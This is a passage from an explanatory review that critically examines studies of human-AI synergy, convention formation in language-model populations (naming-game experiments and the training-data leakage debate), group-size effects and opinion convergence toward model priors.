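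The obvious rival explanation is delegation, since people may simply copy the AI's answers. In the decomposition, this would count as unique AI information, which can't exceed the total information the AI carries alone. Riedl and Rosas take that total to be about zero for questions the AI cannot solve alone. Yet users did better on these questions with AI than without it, by 0.80 (interval 0.59 to 1.01). If these are log-odds, as is usual in such models, the improvement would take someone from 25 percent correct to 43 percent. The people who gained most on questions the AI could solve also tended to gain most on those it could not (correlation 0.80), which we would not expect from copying alone.

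But an AI that fails a question alone may still answer it in conversation. Chang and colleagues examined questions that the AI got right in less than 10 percent of 50 solo attempts, but that a user working with it answered correctly. The AI had given the user the right answer in 49 percent of these conversations with GPT-4o and 43 percent of those with Llama. Chang and colleagues suggest that the user's prompts made this possible, which would be a real effect of interaction. Luck may also have contributed, because an AI that is right 5 percent of the time alone will sometimes be right in a chat, and this analysis included only conversations that ended in a correct answer. In either case, the user may have simply copied the AI's answer at the end.

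Whether a question counts as unsolvable also depends on how researchers ask it. Benchmarks often force a model to reply with a single letter, which leaves it no room to reason. When Chang and colleagues let Llama answer freely, users with Llama did better than Llama alone on 44 percent of questions and worse on 39 percent. That nearly even split is hard to reconcile with Llama scoring only 39 percent alone while people gained 23 points over their own 56 percent by using it, so Llama's low score may come from a stricter format. If researchers used the same format to identify unsolvable questions, those questions would include some that the AI can solve when it has room to write.

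A wrong answer can also contain useful information. Suppose the AI sets up the right equation but makes an arithmetic mistake, which the user corrects. Neither could have solved the problem alone, but Lorge and Solomon's two-stage model would predict their success from skills that can be measured separately.

Riedl and Rosas try to rule out unique human information by arguing that people who fail alone and succeed with AI cannot have brought the solution with them. This again assumes that the solo answer captures everything a person could have done alone. They anticipate the objection that the AI merely draws out knowledge the person already had, and reply that this is synergy by definition, because the knowledge shows up only when the two work together. The reply works if the AI is necessary. If the message "check your answer" would have had the same effect, the knowledge was available without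 the AI, and the first attempt understated what the person could do alone.

The case against redundancy is stronger. Under the minimum rule, redundancy is close to zero wherever the person or the AI knows almost nothing. But this assumes the disputed claim about what the AI knows.

Riedl and Rosas also point out that users went from a wrong answer alone to a right one with AI on 17 to 19 percent of the easiest questions and 31 to 38 percent of the hardest. If these are shares of all answers, the pattern may only reflect that people had more wrong answers to correct on harder questions. If users corrected 54 percent of their wrong answers at every difficulty, the share would be 18 percent on questions that a third of people get wrong alone and 35 percent on questions that 65 percent get wrong.

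### Two null results with very different precision

The positive evidence for synergy comes from theory of mind, which one of Riedl's prompts encouraged in the guessing game. Riedl and Weidmann found that participants' theory of mind predicted how well they did with AI but not how well they did alone. Northeastern University reports that some participants typed "Help me answer this question" without including the question, while others told the chatbot how much maths they knew. Riedl and Rosas report that access to AI did not help when theory of mind was zero, and they take this as a sign that the gain requires both partners to engage.

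The estimate behind that statement is −0.07 in log-odds, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70, so someone who solves half the questions alone could solve anywhere from 30 to 67 percent with AI. If this is a 95 percent interval, the standard error is about 0.39, and a test this noisy would detect a true benefit of 0.80 only about half the time. The data are therefore compatible with no benefit, a large benefit or serious harm. Zero is also presumably near the bottom of the scale, since the average participant clearly benefited, and estimates at the end of a scale tend to depend on the shape of the fitted line.

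A precise estimate of zero would not have settled the matter either, because delegation also predicts little benefit for people with very low theory of mind. They may forget to give the AI the question, and then they get no answer to copy.

Riedl and Weidmann's test for an interaction between users and difficulty is much more informative. In statistics, two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the level of the other, which is different from a person exchanging messages with a chatbot. Here, an interaction would mean that some people benefit from AI mainly on hard questions and others mainly on easy ones. Adding such interactions lowered the measure of predictive accuracy slightly, by 1.7. Riedl and Rosas report 80 percent power to detect a non-linearity as small as 16 percent of the additive effect.

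If the test behaves like an ordinary two-sided test at the 5 percent level, that power implies a standard error of about 6 percent of the additive effect. A nonsignificant estimate is then at most about 11 percent of that effect in either direction, and its 95 percent interval stays within about 22 percent. This is close to an equivalence test, although nobody fixed a margin in advance. The result supports an additive account, in which a person's skill with AI shifts the log-odds by the same amount on easy and hard questions. There could still be small interactions, or interactions unrelated to difficulty, such as when a user who knows physics works with an AI that is weak at it.

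As further evidence, Riedl and Rosas report that answers varied less around their statistical model's predictions than expected, with a dispersion of 0.658 where 1 would be normal. If users and the AI adapted to each other on particular questions, the answers should vary more. However, a flexible model can absorb some of that variation, which also lowers the dispersion. Riedl and Rosas conclude that only the human adapts, though they acknowledge that with a single AI partner, the data cannot isolate effects specific to one pairing.

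### How an additive process can have a synergistic outcome

Riedl and Rosas call the result synergistic but describe the process behind it as additive. Both can be true, because synergy can come from a threshold that turns a sum into success or failure. Suppose a person and an AI each contribute either 0 or 1 point to a problem, and they solve it only if they have 2 points between them. The points add up, but the outcome is the AND function, which has 0.50 bits of synergy under the minimum rule.

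The person and the AI in the example never exchange a message, so synergy again does not prove interaction. Riedl and Rosas report that the study also estimated synergy directly and found a credible positive amount, but a threshold could also produce that. As in Lorge and Solomon's two-stage model, the outcome counts as emergent if one pools whole answers, but not if one pools the points.

In the real study, κ has to be estimated from people working with AI, so additivity does not mean that solo abilities predict how a pair will do. The null result is evidence against a benefit that depends on difficulty differently for different users, but talking to the AI may still help them.

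Additivity also depends on the scale. The table shows what happens if AI adds exactly 0.80 to everybody's log-odds.

| Correct alone | Correct with AI | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 50% | 69% | 19 |
| 20% | 36% | 16 |

There is no interaction in log-odds, but the benefit in percentage points depends heavily on where a person starts. Conversely, a uniform gain of 10 percentage points is an increase of 0.41 in log-odds for someone who starts at 50 percent and 1.21 for someone who starts at 85 percent. Riedl and Weidmann report that lower-ability users get the largest boost from AI. If they measure the boost in percentage points, an identical log-odds shift for everyone could produce some of that pattern, because people near 100 percent have little room to improve.

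The right scale depends on the purpose. Log-odds suit a model of ability, while a school that wants to know how many more questions its students will get right should use percentage points. Some interactions are present on either scale. If AI helped on hard questions and hurt on easy ones, no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores could make the effect additive.

### When the AI alone is the baseline

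So far, "synergy" has meant either doing better than a person alone or carrying information that neither source carries separately. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls the first of these "human augmentation" and reserves "synergy" for human-AI pairs that outperform both the person alone and the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, use the stricter standard, comparing human-AI pairs with the better of the person and the AI alone. They used the same standard in a 2024 meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, which found that pairs beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but trailed the better of the two by 0.23. MIT Sloan gives the example of detecting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 55 percent of the time, pairs 69 percent and the AI alone 73 percent.

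The 2026 update covers generative AI and draws on an almost entirely new set of studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, human-AI pairs outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the effect sizes included a measurement of the AI alone. Among those, pairs did worse than the better of the two partners working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.18 to 0.52). AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so errors may remain, though the agreement with the 2024 result is somewhat reassuring.

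By this standard, the largest gain in Riedl and Weidmann's study is the least convincing case of synergy. On ChatBench's maths questions, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. Across all subjects, they did worse than GPT-4o on 57 percent of questions and better on 15 percent. Synergy is more likely with Llama. If it really gets only 39 percent alone, the person is the stronger partner and the pair beats both. This advantage may vanish if Llama is much more accurate when it answers freely.

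A human-AI team can outperform its better partner only if it can tell when that partner is wrong. Someone who knows only that the AI detects 73 percent of fake reviews and people 55 percent can do no better than follow the AI every time. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a more general theorem that synergy is usually impossible if the rule for combining answers depends only on each partner's overall accuracy.

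Results varied widely between studies, so the average shortfall does not rule out synergy in particular settings. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different subtasks, although part of that benefit could come from dividing the labour without exchanging ideas. In the forecasting pilot, the people the researchers classed as validators did worse than both the AI alone and unaided people, which a single average for everyone using AI would hide. Many experiments may also give people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the 2024 data and finds positive synergy where people received both AI explanations and feedback on the outcome, and negative synergy where they received explanations without feedback. The comparison is between different studies,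 so other differences between them may explain the contrast.

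## Shared conventions among language models: interaction or remembered training data

When a group of language models settles on a shared convention, the models may be drawing on their training data, which includes decades of research on how conventions form. In 2025, two research teams disagreed about whether the models in one experiment had formed a convention by interacting or had reproduced what they learned from that research.

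### The naming game

The experiment is a version of the naming game, which goes back to work by Luc Steels in 1995. A population has to agree on a name for something, but agents only meet in pairs. In the standard mathematical model, each agent keeps a list of names, which starts out empty, and every meeting follows the same steps:

1. A random speaker says a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
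2. If the hearer's list contains that name, both agents delete every other name.
3. If it doesn't, the hearer adds the name to its list.

If the speaker says "ku" and the hearer knows "ku" and "to", both keep only "ku". If the hearer knows only "to", it adds "ku". Eventually the whole population uses the same name, although each agent interacts with only one partner at a time. The rules don't favour any name, so which one becomes shared is random.

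In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli replaced these simple agents with language models. Their main experiment used 24 copies of one model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen copies each picked one of ten letters at the same time. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise both lost 50. Each agent then saw what its partner had picked, and its prompt listed its last five interactions. The prompt described a game between Player 1 and Player 2, without mentioning a population, and the agents got no reward for agreement across the group.

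Two agents that pick at random from ten letters match 10 percent of the time. But in populations of all four models, every agent came to give the same letter consistently. This took about 15 population rounds (a unit of time that scales with the number of agents) for Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and longer for the older Llama-2-70b. Llama-3 populations also converged with 200 agents and with all 26 letters of the alphabet.

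When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, the populations settled on "A". A shared bias explains this result, since individual agents overwhelmingly picked "A" before interacting with other agents.

### Biased groups of unbiased agents

More surprisingly, Flint Ashery and colleagues report that agents with an empty memory picked the letters Q and M about equally often, but the populations usually settled on M.

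| Model | Agents that first picked M | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2,435 of 5,000 | 40 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,079 of 10,000 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5,016 of 10,000 | 26 of 40 |
| Llama-2-70b | 5,010 of 10,000 | 36 of 40 |

The claim that individuals are unbiased rests on null results, with p-values from 0.068 to 0.849. Null results alone are weak support for this claim, because even a small individual bias can decide the outcome in the mathematical model. The evidence is stronger for Llama-3, whose agents picked M slightly less than half the time, with a 95 percent interval from 47.3 to 50.1 percent. This nearly rules out an initial preference for M, yet all 40 populations chose M.

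The evidence of collective bias is much weaker for Claude, whose populations split 26 to 14. If they had no preference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 8 percent of the time, so they would count as unbiased too under the test that Flint Ashery and colleagues apply to individual agents. Flint Ashery and colleagues also report a collective bias for Llama-3 populations that chose between F and J. These split 24 to 16, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 27 percent of the time.

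To find where the bias comes from, Flint Ashery and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 agents different short histories and recorded which letter they picked next. Agents repeated their letter 99.4 percent of the time after one successful round and switched to their partner's letter 97.3 percent of the time after one failure. If agents always followed this rule, no convention could form, because a pair that failed would swap letters, and a population with twelve agents on Q and twelve on M would stay evenly split.

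Longer histories break the deadlock. Suppose two agents have each failed once and switched letters. They then meet and fail again, one playing M and the other Q. The agent that just played M picks M next with probability 0.549, and the one that just played Q picks M with probability 0.848. The expected number of M choices between them therefore rises from 1 to about 1.4, whereas it would stay at 1 if the model treated the letters alike.

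So the agents are unbiased only when their memory is empty. As with Lorge and Solomon's two-stage model, whether the collective bias is emergent depends on what one pools. Pooling the agents' first picks doesn't explain the bias, but combining the rule for pairing agents with a complete record of how one agent responds to every possible history would.

The same asymmetry affects how easily a minority can overturn a convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one letter, then added committed agents that always played the other. Experiments with people had suggested that a committed minority must make up about 25 percent of the group to change its convention. Llama-3 populations abandoned Q with only one committed agent among 48, but took six to abandon M. Llama-2 populations took 11 of 24 to abandon Q and 16 of 24 to abandon M. Claude populations took 5 of 24 in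 both directions, which is consistent with there being only weak evidence that they prefer either letter.

### The leakage objection

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections. They point out that the simulation code makes agents shorten their list of names after a match, as in the standard model, so it is trivial that agents repeat a successful name. Their main objection is that the training data probably includes papers on coordination games, so an agent may identify the set-up, apply the strategy from those papers of sticking with whatever worked, and reproduce a known result.

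They tested this by showing 14 models the rules of the game and asking whether it resembled any existing theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. They repeated this ten times per model. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer models, though still many, predicted the convergence correctly.

A model that can name a game when asked about social science theory may not use that knowledge when it plays. The test also doesn't include an invented game for comparison, which would show how often models report recognising a game that can't have been in their training data. The 14 models included Llama-3-70B and a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not Llama-3.1-70B or Llama-2-70b. Still, the answers make it plausible that some agents had learned a good strategy before playing.

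Barrie and Törnberg don't think disguising the game would solve the problem, because a model could still recognise its structure. They would want a completely new game that also correctly models some interesting human behaviour. They add that people have the same problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

### The reply

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defend the update rule as a standard part of the naming game. Two agents that have just agreed will next meet others that may have agreed on a different name, so sticking with a successful name can slow agreement across the population. They also argue that a rule treating all names alike cannot explain why some names win more often.

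Their data give another reason to doubt that paring down explains the results. Llama-3.1 agents that had just matched on M still picked Q 1 percent of the time, so Q remained available to them. The group's later model of the game has no deletion step, yet almost all of its populations converge.

On leakage, the reply makes several arguments:

- **Two players.** When Barrie and Törnberg asked how the game would converge "globally", the models described two players locking in a choice. Flint Ashery and colleagues asked directly whether the opponent was one player or a population, five times per model, and every answer was one player. Most research on the naming game involves populations, so the models don't seem to be recalling it.
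- **Lock-in.** If every pair kept its first successful name, different pairs would keep different names and the population would never agree.
- **Equal options.** A payoff that treats all letters alike gives the models no correct letter to remember. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose the game partly for this reason. In informal trials of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, most models said that they based their choices on published research.
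- **Changed conventions.** Committed minorities overturn conventions, so agents respond to what their partners do and don't follow a fixed script.
- **An unstable convention.** Llama-3.1 populations that started with full agreement on Q abandoned it for M without any committed agents.
- **Recognition and use.** The prompt may override what a model remembers, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, models don't play as someone who knew the literature would.

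A committed minority can change a group's convention, but this is weaker evidence for interaction than it seems, because an agent that remembers only "try to match your partner" would also switch once enough partners played something else. The size of the minority needed is stronger evidence against recall. Models that recalled the published experiments should switch when the minority reaches around 25 percent, but the thresholds ranged from 2 to 67 percent.

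The unstable convention is the best evidence in the reply. The questioned models recommended sticking with a successful choice, but Llama-3.1 agents that had always succeeded with Q did not stick with it. However, nobody in this exchange asked Llama-3.1-70B what it would recommend, so it may have remembered something different.

### What the two accounts predict

Two explanations are observationally equivalent in an experiment if they predict the same data. The Bayes factor between them is then 1, and repeating the experiment won't change it. If interaction and leakage from training data are equivalent in this sense, the results can't favour either one, although Barrie and Törnberg's May 2025 abstract calls leakage the better explanation.

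But leakage doesn't remove the need for interaction. An agent that has read every paper on coordination still doesn't know which of ten equivalent letters its partner will pick, and 24 such agents would match 10 percent of the time if they never saw each other's choices. Leakage can explain why each agent follows a sensible rule, but the agents arrive at the same letter because they see each other's choices. By the definition used so far, the agreement comes from interaction whether or not the rule came from training data.

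The dispute is therefore mostly about where the rule came from. This matters a great deal to anyone treating the experiment as a discovery about how societies form. It also matters for the stricter sense of "emergent" that Rogers and Luccioni discuss, which excludes anything with a basis in the training data. Flint Ashery and colleagues instead use the word for group-wide coordination that arises from local interactions without a central authority.

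Researchers need a setting where the two explanations predict different results. Some of the obvious changes to a setting do little to distinguish them.

| Change | Result | What it says about recall of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Random six-character strings as names | Biased consensus still forms | Little, since the structure is the same |
| Rules told as a story or in bullet points | Biased consensus still forms | Little, for the same reason |
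| Reward and penalty of equal size | Similar dynamics | Little, since matching is still best |
| Model without instruction tuning | A lean appears by the second interaction | Little, since it read similar text |
| Start from agreement on the less favoured letter | Llama-3.1 abandons it | Evidence against recall of "stick with success" |

For the model without instruction tuning (the later training that teaches a model to follow requests), having any history in the prompt may be enough to produce a bias, whether or not the history came from a partner that was trying to coordinate. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the model's two names A and B. The model picked B 50.6 percent of the time with an empty memory and 63.0 percent after one interaction. Even after a successful round on A, it picked B 53.4 percent of the time. Researchers could check whether any history is enough by showing agents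 histories from random players.

Rewarding partners for choosing differently would test for recall better than a smaller penalty does, because an agent that only repeats the familiar solution would fail. A game that no text describes would be an even better test, but neither side of the exchange ran one.

In reference games, one player describes an item so that the other can pick it out, and human partners gradually develop their own shorthand. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared real pairs of agents with pseudo-pairs, a form of surrogate data in which the two agents have no shared history. The agents' word choices overlapped almost completely in both, so the overlap didn't come from interaction. Copies of a model can easily look coordinated just because they are alike. People, however, did develop wording specific to their partner.

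However, similar agents don't always coordinate well without interacting first. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents with no earlier interaction on nine coordination problems and reported failures in problems ranging from a simple game to the card game Hanabi. Some agents relied on an arbitrary convention of their own, which worked poorly with other agents.

In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) varied what agents could keep from their interactions. A sender and a receiver had to invent a code using only their shared history. Agents with a private notebook coordinated most reliably, scoring 0.867 with 25 available signals, while agents without lasting memory got worse as the vocabulary grew. A notebook doesn't change what a model learned in training, so recall of training data alone can't explain the difference. But the notebook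 might help a model carry out a strategy it remembers from training.

### From two agents to ten thousand

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), Ariel Flint (Flint Ashery in the earlier paper), Aiello and colleagues studied how the collective bias depends on group size. They used four models, Phi-4, GPT-4o, Qwen QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, and eleven pairs of words with social associations, such as "her" and "his".

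Running thousands of language models at once would be very expensive. But with two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories, including the empty one. Flint and colleagues measured each model's probability of picking either word for every memory, then had simulated agents choose words using those probabilities. Direct runs with the language models agreed closely with these simulations.

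Their baseline is the standard naming game with agents that always have the same individual bias, whatever their memory contains. In that model, interaction can only amplify the bias. In simulated groups of 24, Flint and colleagues found amplification and two further patterns:

- Llama agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that chose "Mexican" more reliably.
- Llama and GPT agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
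- Llama and GPT agents that leaned towards "straight" over "gay" formed groups that favoured "gay".

Individual agents had nearly the same tendencies for "her" and "his" in all four models, but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. GPT groups chose "African" over "White" 59.9 percent of the time with 3 agents, 72.0 percent with 10, 98.1 percent with 100 and essentially always with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to around 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more.

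Flint and colleagues explain this with equations for an infinitely large population. Early chance can lead a small group to agree on either word, but chance averages out in large groups, which follow the average drift. For most pairs, either agreement on the weaker word is unstable, or agreement on either word is stable and the starting conditions lead to the stronger one. For Llama with "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, and large groups stay mixed.

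### Can memory explain the effect of size?

A majority vote among agents that never interact also becomes more certain as the group grows, so growing certainty alone is not evidence of interaction. If each agent independently picks a word with probability 0.55, the majority favours that word 57 percent of the time with 3 agents, about 84 percent with 101, and about 99.9 percent with 1,001. A shared preference from the training data, combined with pooling the agents' choices, is enough to make the outcome depend non-linearly on group size.

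Neither voting nor the naming game with a fixed bias allows a group to reverse its choice at six agents. In both baselines, when agents lean towards "straight", a larger group is more certain to choose it. The reversal is therefore good evidence that agents' responses to each other matter, beyond the preferences they start with.

The agents can't be recalling facts about group size, because the prompt never mentions a group and the stored probabilities are the same for 2 agents and 10,000. But the simulation doesn't show that their responses are independent of training, since it would produce the same curves wherever the probabilities came from, including partly memorized papers on coordination. Flint and colleagues suggest that individual bias may reflect patterns in the training text, as well as later training and the wording of the prompt.

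If the memory account covers everything a model learned about how to respond to a history, it can explain almost any result, including non-linear effects of group size such as reversal, because all of a model's behaviour depends on its training. The narrower claim that models remember the game and its solution is more useful because evidence could count against it. It gives no reason to expect a reversal at six agents, or groups that never settle on either "less" or "more".

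Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, accepts that the original experiment genuinely moved from disorder to order. The PIMMUR validity principles are part of a wider dispute about simulated societies whose opinions converge.

### A thousand agents that agree

In August 2026, news reports described 1,000 AI agents that reached agreement without being told to. The underlying study, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2026, *Science Advances*), uses a different game. According to Öz (2026) in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, every agent starts with one of two arbitrary options. One at a time, agents see what all the others currently choose and then choose again.

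De Marzo and colleagues tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families at different group sizes. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no reward for agreeing, and their prompts didn't tell them to follow the majority. Neither option was better. These controls rule out payoffs, instructions and a correct answer as reasons for the agreement.

That leaves a tendency to follow the majority, which De Marzo and colleagues measure as a "majority force". Suppose 60 percent of the other agents choose option A. If an agent picks A with probability 0.6, the expected majority stays the same, as in the urn model of debate. If it picks A with probability 0.7, the majority tends to grow until everyone agrees. The force can be strong enough to produce agreement in small groups but too weak in large ones. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*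 reports that the force weakened in most models as groups grew.

Groups of up to about 30 Llama 3 70B agents could reliably agree, as could groups of up to about 80 GPT-4o agents. The estimated limit for GPT-4 Turbo was around 1,000 agents, and groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. Agreement is thus harder for larger groups here, whereas in the naming game the outcome mostly becomes more predictable as groups grow. More capable models generally had higher limits. This may be simply because weaker models lose track of long lists of choices, which a researcher could test by showing a single agent made-up lists of different lengths.

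Showing every agent the whole group's choices also makes the result less relevant to the naming game. In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues write that experiments that report the collective state to participants can't, strictly speaking, test whether coordination arises from purely local incentives. The controls also don't show why the models followed the majority. Models may have learned to do so from text about how people behave in crowds, and a prompt without rewards or instructions would not remove what they learned.

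## Converging opinions: social influence or the model's own prior

The naming game has no correct letter, but when agents discuss whether the Earth is flat, the model they run on already tends toward one answer. The group may agree because its members influence one another, or because each one reverts to that answer.

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ten copies of GPT-3.5 different personas and opinions, with opinions rated from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive). At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet about a claim, and another read it and reported its own belief. The 15 claims all had known answers, and each came in a true and a false version, such as that global warming is real or that it is a government conspiracy.

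The opinions started out evenly spread, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49. By the end, the mean was −1.33 for the false versions and +0.52 for the true ones, and the standard deviation had fallen to 0.60 and 0.66 respectively. Chuang and colleagues concluded that the agents drift towards an accurate consensus, and attributed this to a bias inherent in the model.

### Two explanations for agreement

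If agents average their opinions, each one moves part of the way towards the opinions it reads. If they follow the model's prior, each moves towards the answer the model gives before reading any other agent's opinion. Both processes bring opinions closer together, so agreement alone can't distinguish them. But if the group's mean opinion starts at 0, averaging among equally influential agents keeps it there, while a prior moves it towards the model's own answer.

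Chuang and colleagues also ran a control in which agents with the same personas reported their opinions ten times without reading any tweets. Their opinions also tended to move towards the truth, so the drift did not require conversation.

In another run, all ten agents began with the strong belief that global warming is a hoax. Their mean opinion fell from +2 to −1.3, although averaging identical opinions can't change them. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) applies the same logic more generally. In some model families, opinions move outside the range where they started, which averaging can never cause.

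However, some results suggest that the prior and the conversation can work together. When all ten agents started out strongly denying that global warming is real, the mean rose only from −2 to −1.2. When opinions on the same claim started out evenly spread, the group ended at +2. The model's prior was the same in both cases, so it seems to have mattered whether anyone in the group voiced the true view. This evidence comes from a few runs on one topic.

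### Regressing the final opinion on the first

Yang turned such comparisons into a diagnostic in a June 2026 preprint. The researcher runs the group from several different initial mean opinions and regresses the final mean on the initial mean. Averaging predicts a slope near 1, because the group's mean stays where it began, while a prior predicts a slope near 0, because the group ends at the same mean wherever it starts.

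Let m0 be the initial mean, p the prior, and k the strength of the prior's pull, from 0 to 1. The final mean is

m* = (1 − k)m0 + kp

The slope is 1 − k, and the bias (the distance the group moves) is k(p − m0). Suppose p = 71 on a scale from 0 to 100, and k = 0.8. A group that starts at 15 ends at 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 71 = 59.8, and a group that starts at 90 ends at 74.8. The starting points differ by 75 and the end points by 15, so the slope is 15/75 = 0.2.

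The researcher needs both the slope and the bias, because a group that starts near the prior will barely move, however strong the pull toward it is.

The formula comes from a simple model of each round. An agent gives weight γ to its neighbours' opinions, weight η to the prior, and the remaining weight to its own initial opinion. When the mean stops changing, it satisfies

m* = γm* + (1 − γ − η)m0 + ηp

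Solving for m* gives the formula above, with k = η/(1 − γ). If η = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, then k = 0.8. Without neighbours, k would be 0.4. Interaction therefore doubles the prior's effect in this example, because the neighbours are moving towards the prior too. Yang calls consensus with a slope near 0 an artifact of the model. Such a slope shows that the prior determines where the group ends up, but it doesn't show that interaction contributed nothing.

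A slope of 1 does not prove averaging either, since agents that ignore each other and never change their minds would also produce it. The researcher has to check that opinions get closer together. Opinions did so in Yang's separate test of two opposed communities, where the final gap was 38 to 55 percent of the initial one across five models.

The length of the run can also affect the slope. Yang found that the models whose opinions moved in free-text discussion held on to their latest opinion rather than their initial one. When models update this way, any steady pull toward the prior eventually brings the group to it, and the slope after t rounds is (1 − η)^t. For η = 0.1, the slope is 0.66 after 4 rounds and 0.12 after 20. An intermediate slope may therefore depend as much on when the researcher stopped the run as on the model.

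### Results by model and claim

Yang tested six claims on four models, with five runs each. The table gives the bias in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Claim | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work, social media, nuclear power, GMO safety | −1.0 to +1.5 | +0.3 to +0.6 | −0.2 to +1.0 | −0.3 to 0.0 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −28.3 | −26.6 | −6.5 | −0.4 |
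| The Earth is flat | −46.2 | −46.1 | −18.4 | −0.2 |

On the four more debatable claims, the bias was near zero and the slope near 1 for every model. On the two settled claims, Claude and GPT-5.5 moved far towards their priors, while Gemini didn't move. For Claude on the flat-Earth claim, the slope was −0.07, so k was about 1. Its prior was about 2 and the average starting point was about 48, so the predicted bias was −46, almost exactly what Yang measured.

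Yang counts a result as an artifact if the 95 percent interval for the bias excludes zero, but does not apply this rule consistently. DeepSeek's bias on vaccines was −6.5, give or take 1.8, which excludes zero, yet Yang classes it as averaging. The intervals for several of the small biases on debatable claims also exclude zero. Yang's classification makes sense if small biases don't matter, but that requires a margin for what counts as small, ideally fixed in advance as in an equivalence test.

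Yang presents these results as a correction to Chuang and colleagues, which is somewhat unfair. Yang says they confused averaging on debatable claims with a prior on settled facts, but they tested only claims with known answers and had already named the model's bias as the cause. Yang does add evidence that the effect depends heavily on the claim and the model. Chuang and colleagues' data also hint that the model matters. When agents kept a summary of their experiences, the mean on false claims was −1.37 for GPT-3.5 and −0.38 for Vicuna-33B.

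Studies using other methods also find that the prior plays a large role. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) had pairs of agents discuss 12 topics for five rounds, then fitted a statistical model that separates the partner's influence from three biases. The pull towards the language model's default stance explained the most in all six language models tested. Interaction mattered relatively more in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1, but these also changed their opinions the least, so their biases may simply have been weaker.

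Brockers and colleagues also found that some models tend to agree with whatever statement the researcher gives them, even when the researcher negates it. This tendency can produce agreement between models without averaging or a shared belief about the topic. Llama had a strong tendency to agree, while Qwen tended to disagree. A researcher who tests only one version of a claim could mistake either tendency for a prior about the topic.

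*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that adding a bias specific to the model and topic improves predictions more than any other mechanism it considers. Among the LLMs tested, neighbours' opinions had almost no influence on Llama 3.1 and the most influence on Qwen3.

The best causal evidence comes from changing the model's prior. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) reports that after a model was fine-tuned towards a political viewpoint, its agents' attitudes shifted towards that viewpoint in repeated debates with the same agent descriptions. Brockers and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change and found that the opinion its agents converged on shifted accordingly. Since the discussion set-up stayed the same, these shifts are hard to explain by agents averaging their opinions.

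### Why the facts needed answers in the middle of the scale

The flat-Earth result could come from the scale's lower limit instead of attraction to the model's prior. The two are hard to distinguish here because the prior is close to 0, the bottom of the scale. If agents lowered their agreement by ten points every round, without being drawn to any particular value, they would all be at 0 after ten rounds wherever they started, and the slope would also be 0.

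Yang therefore repeated the test with three quantities whose true values lie inside the scale: the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (71), of the human body that is water (60), and of the air that is oxygen (21). If groups starting at 15 and groups starting at 90 both move to 71, a general push in one direction can't explain it, and neither can the limits of the scale. The table shows the slopes, averaged over three runs.

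| Model | Water on Earth | Water in the body | Oxygen in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Qwen's groups converged on the right answer every time, so priors can determine a consensus without any effect from the scale's limits. Gemini's groups mostly stayed where they started, even when that was far from the truth. By Yang's standard, only Gemini's consensus is genuinely social, but it is less accurate than Qwen's.

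### A number in place of a neighbour

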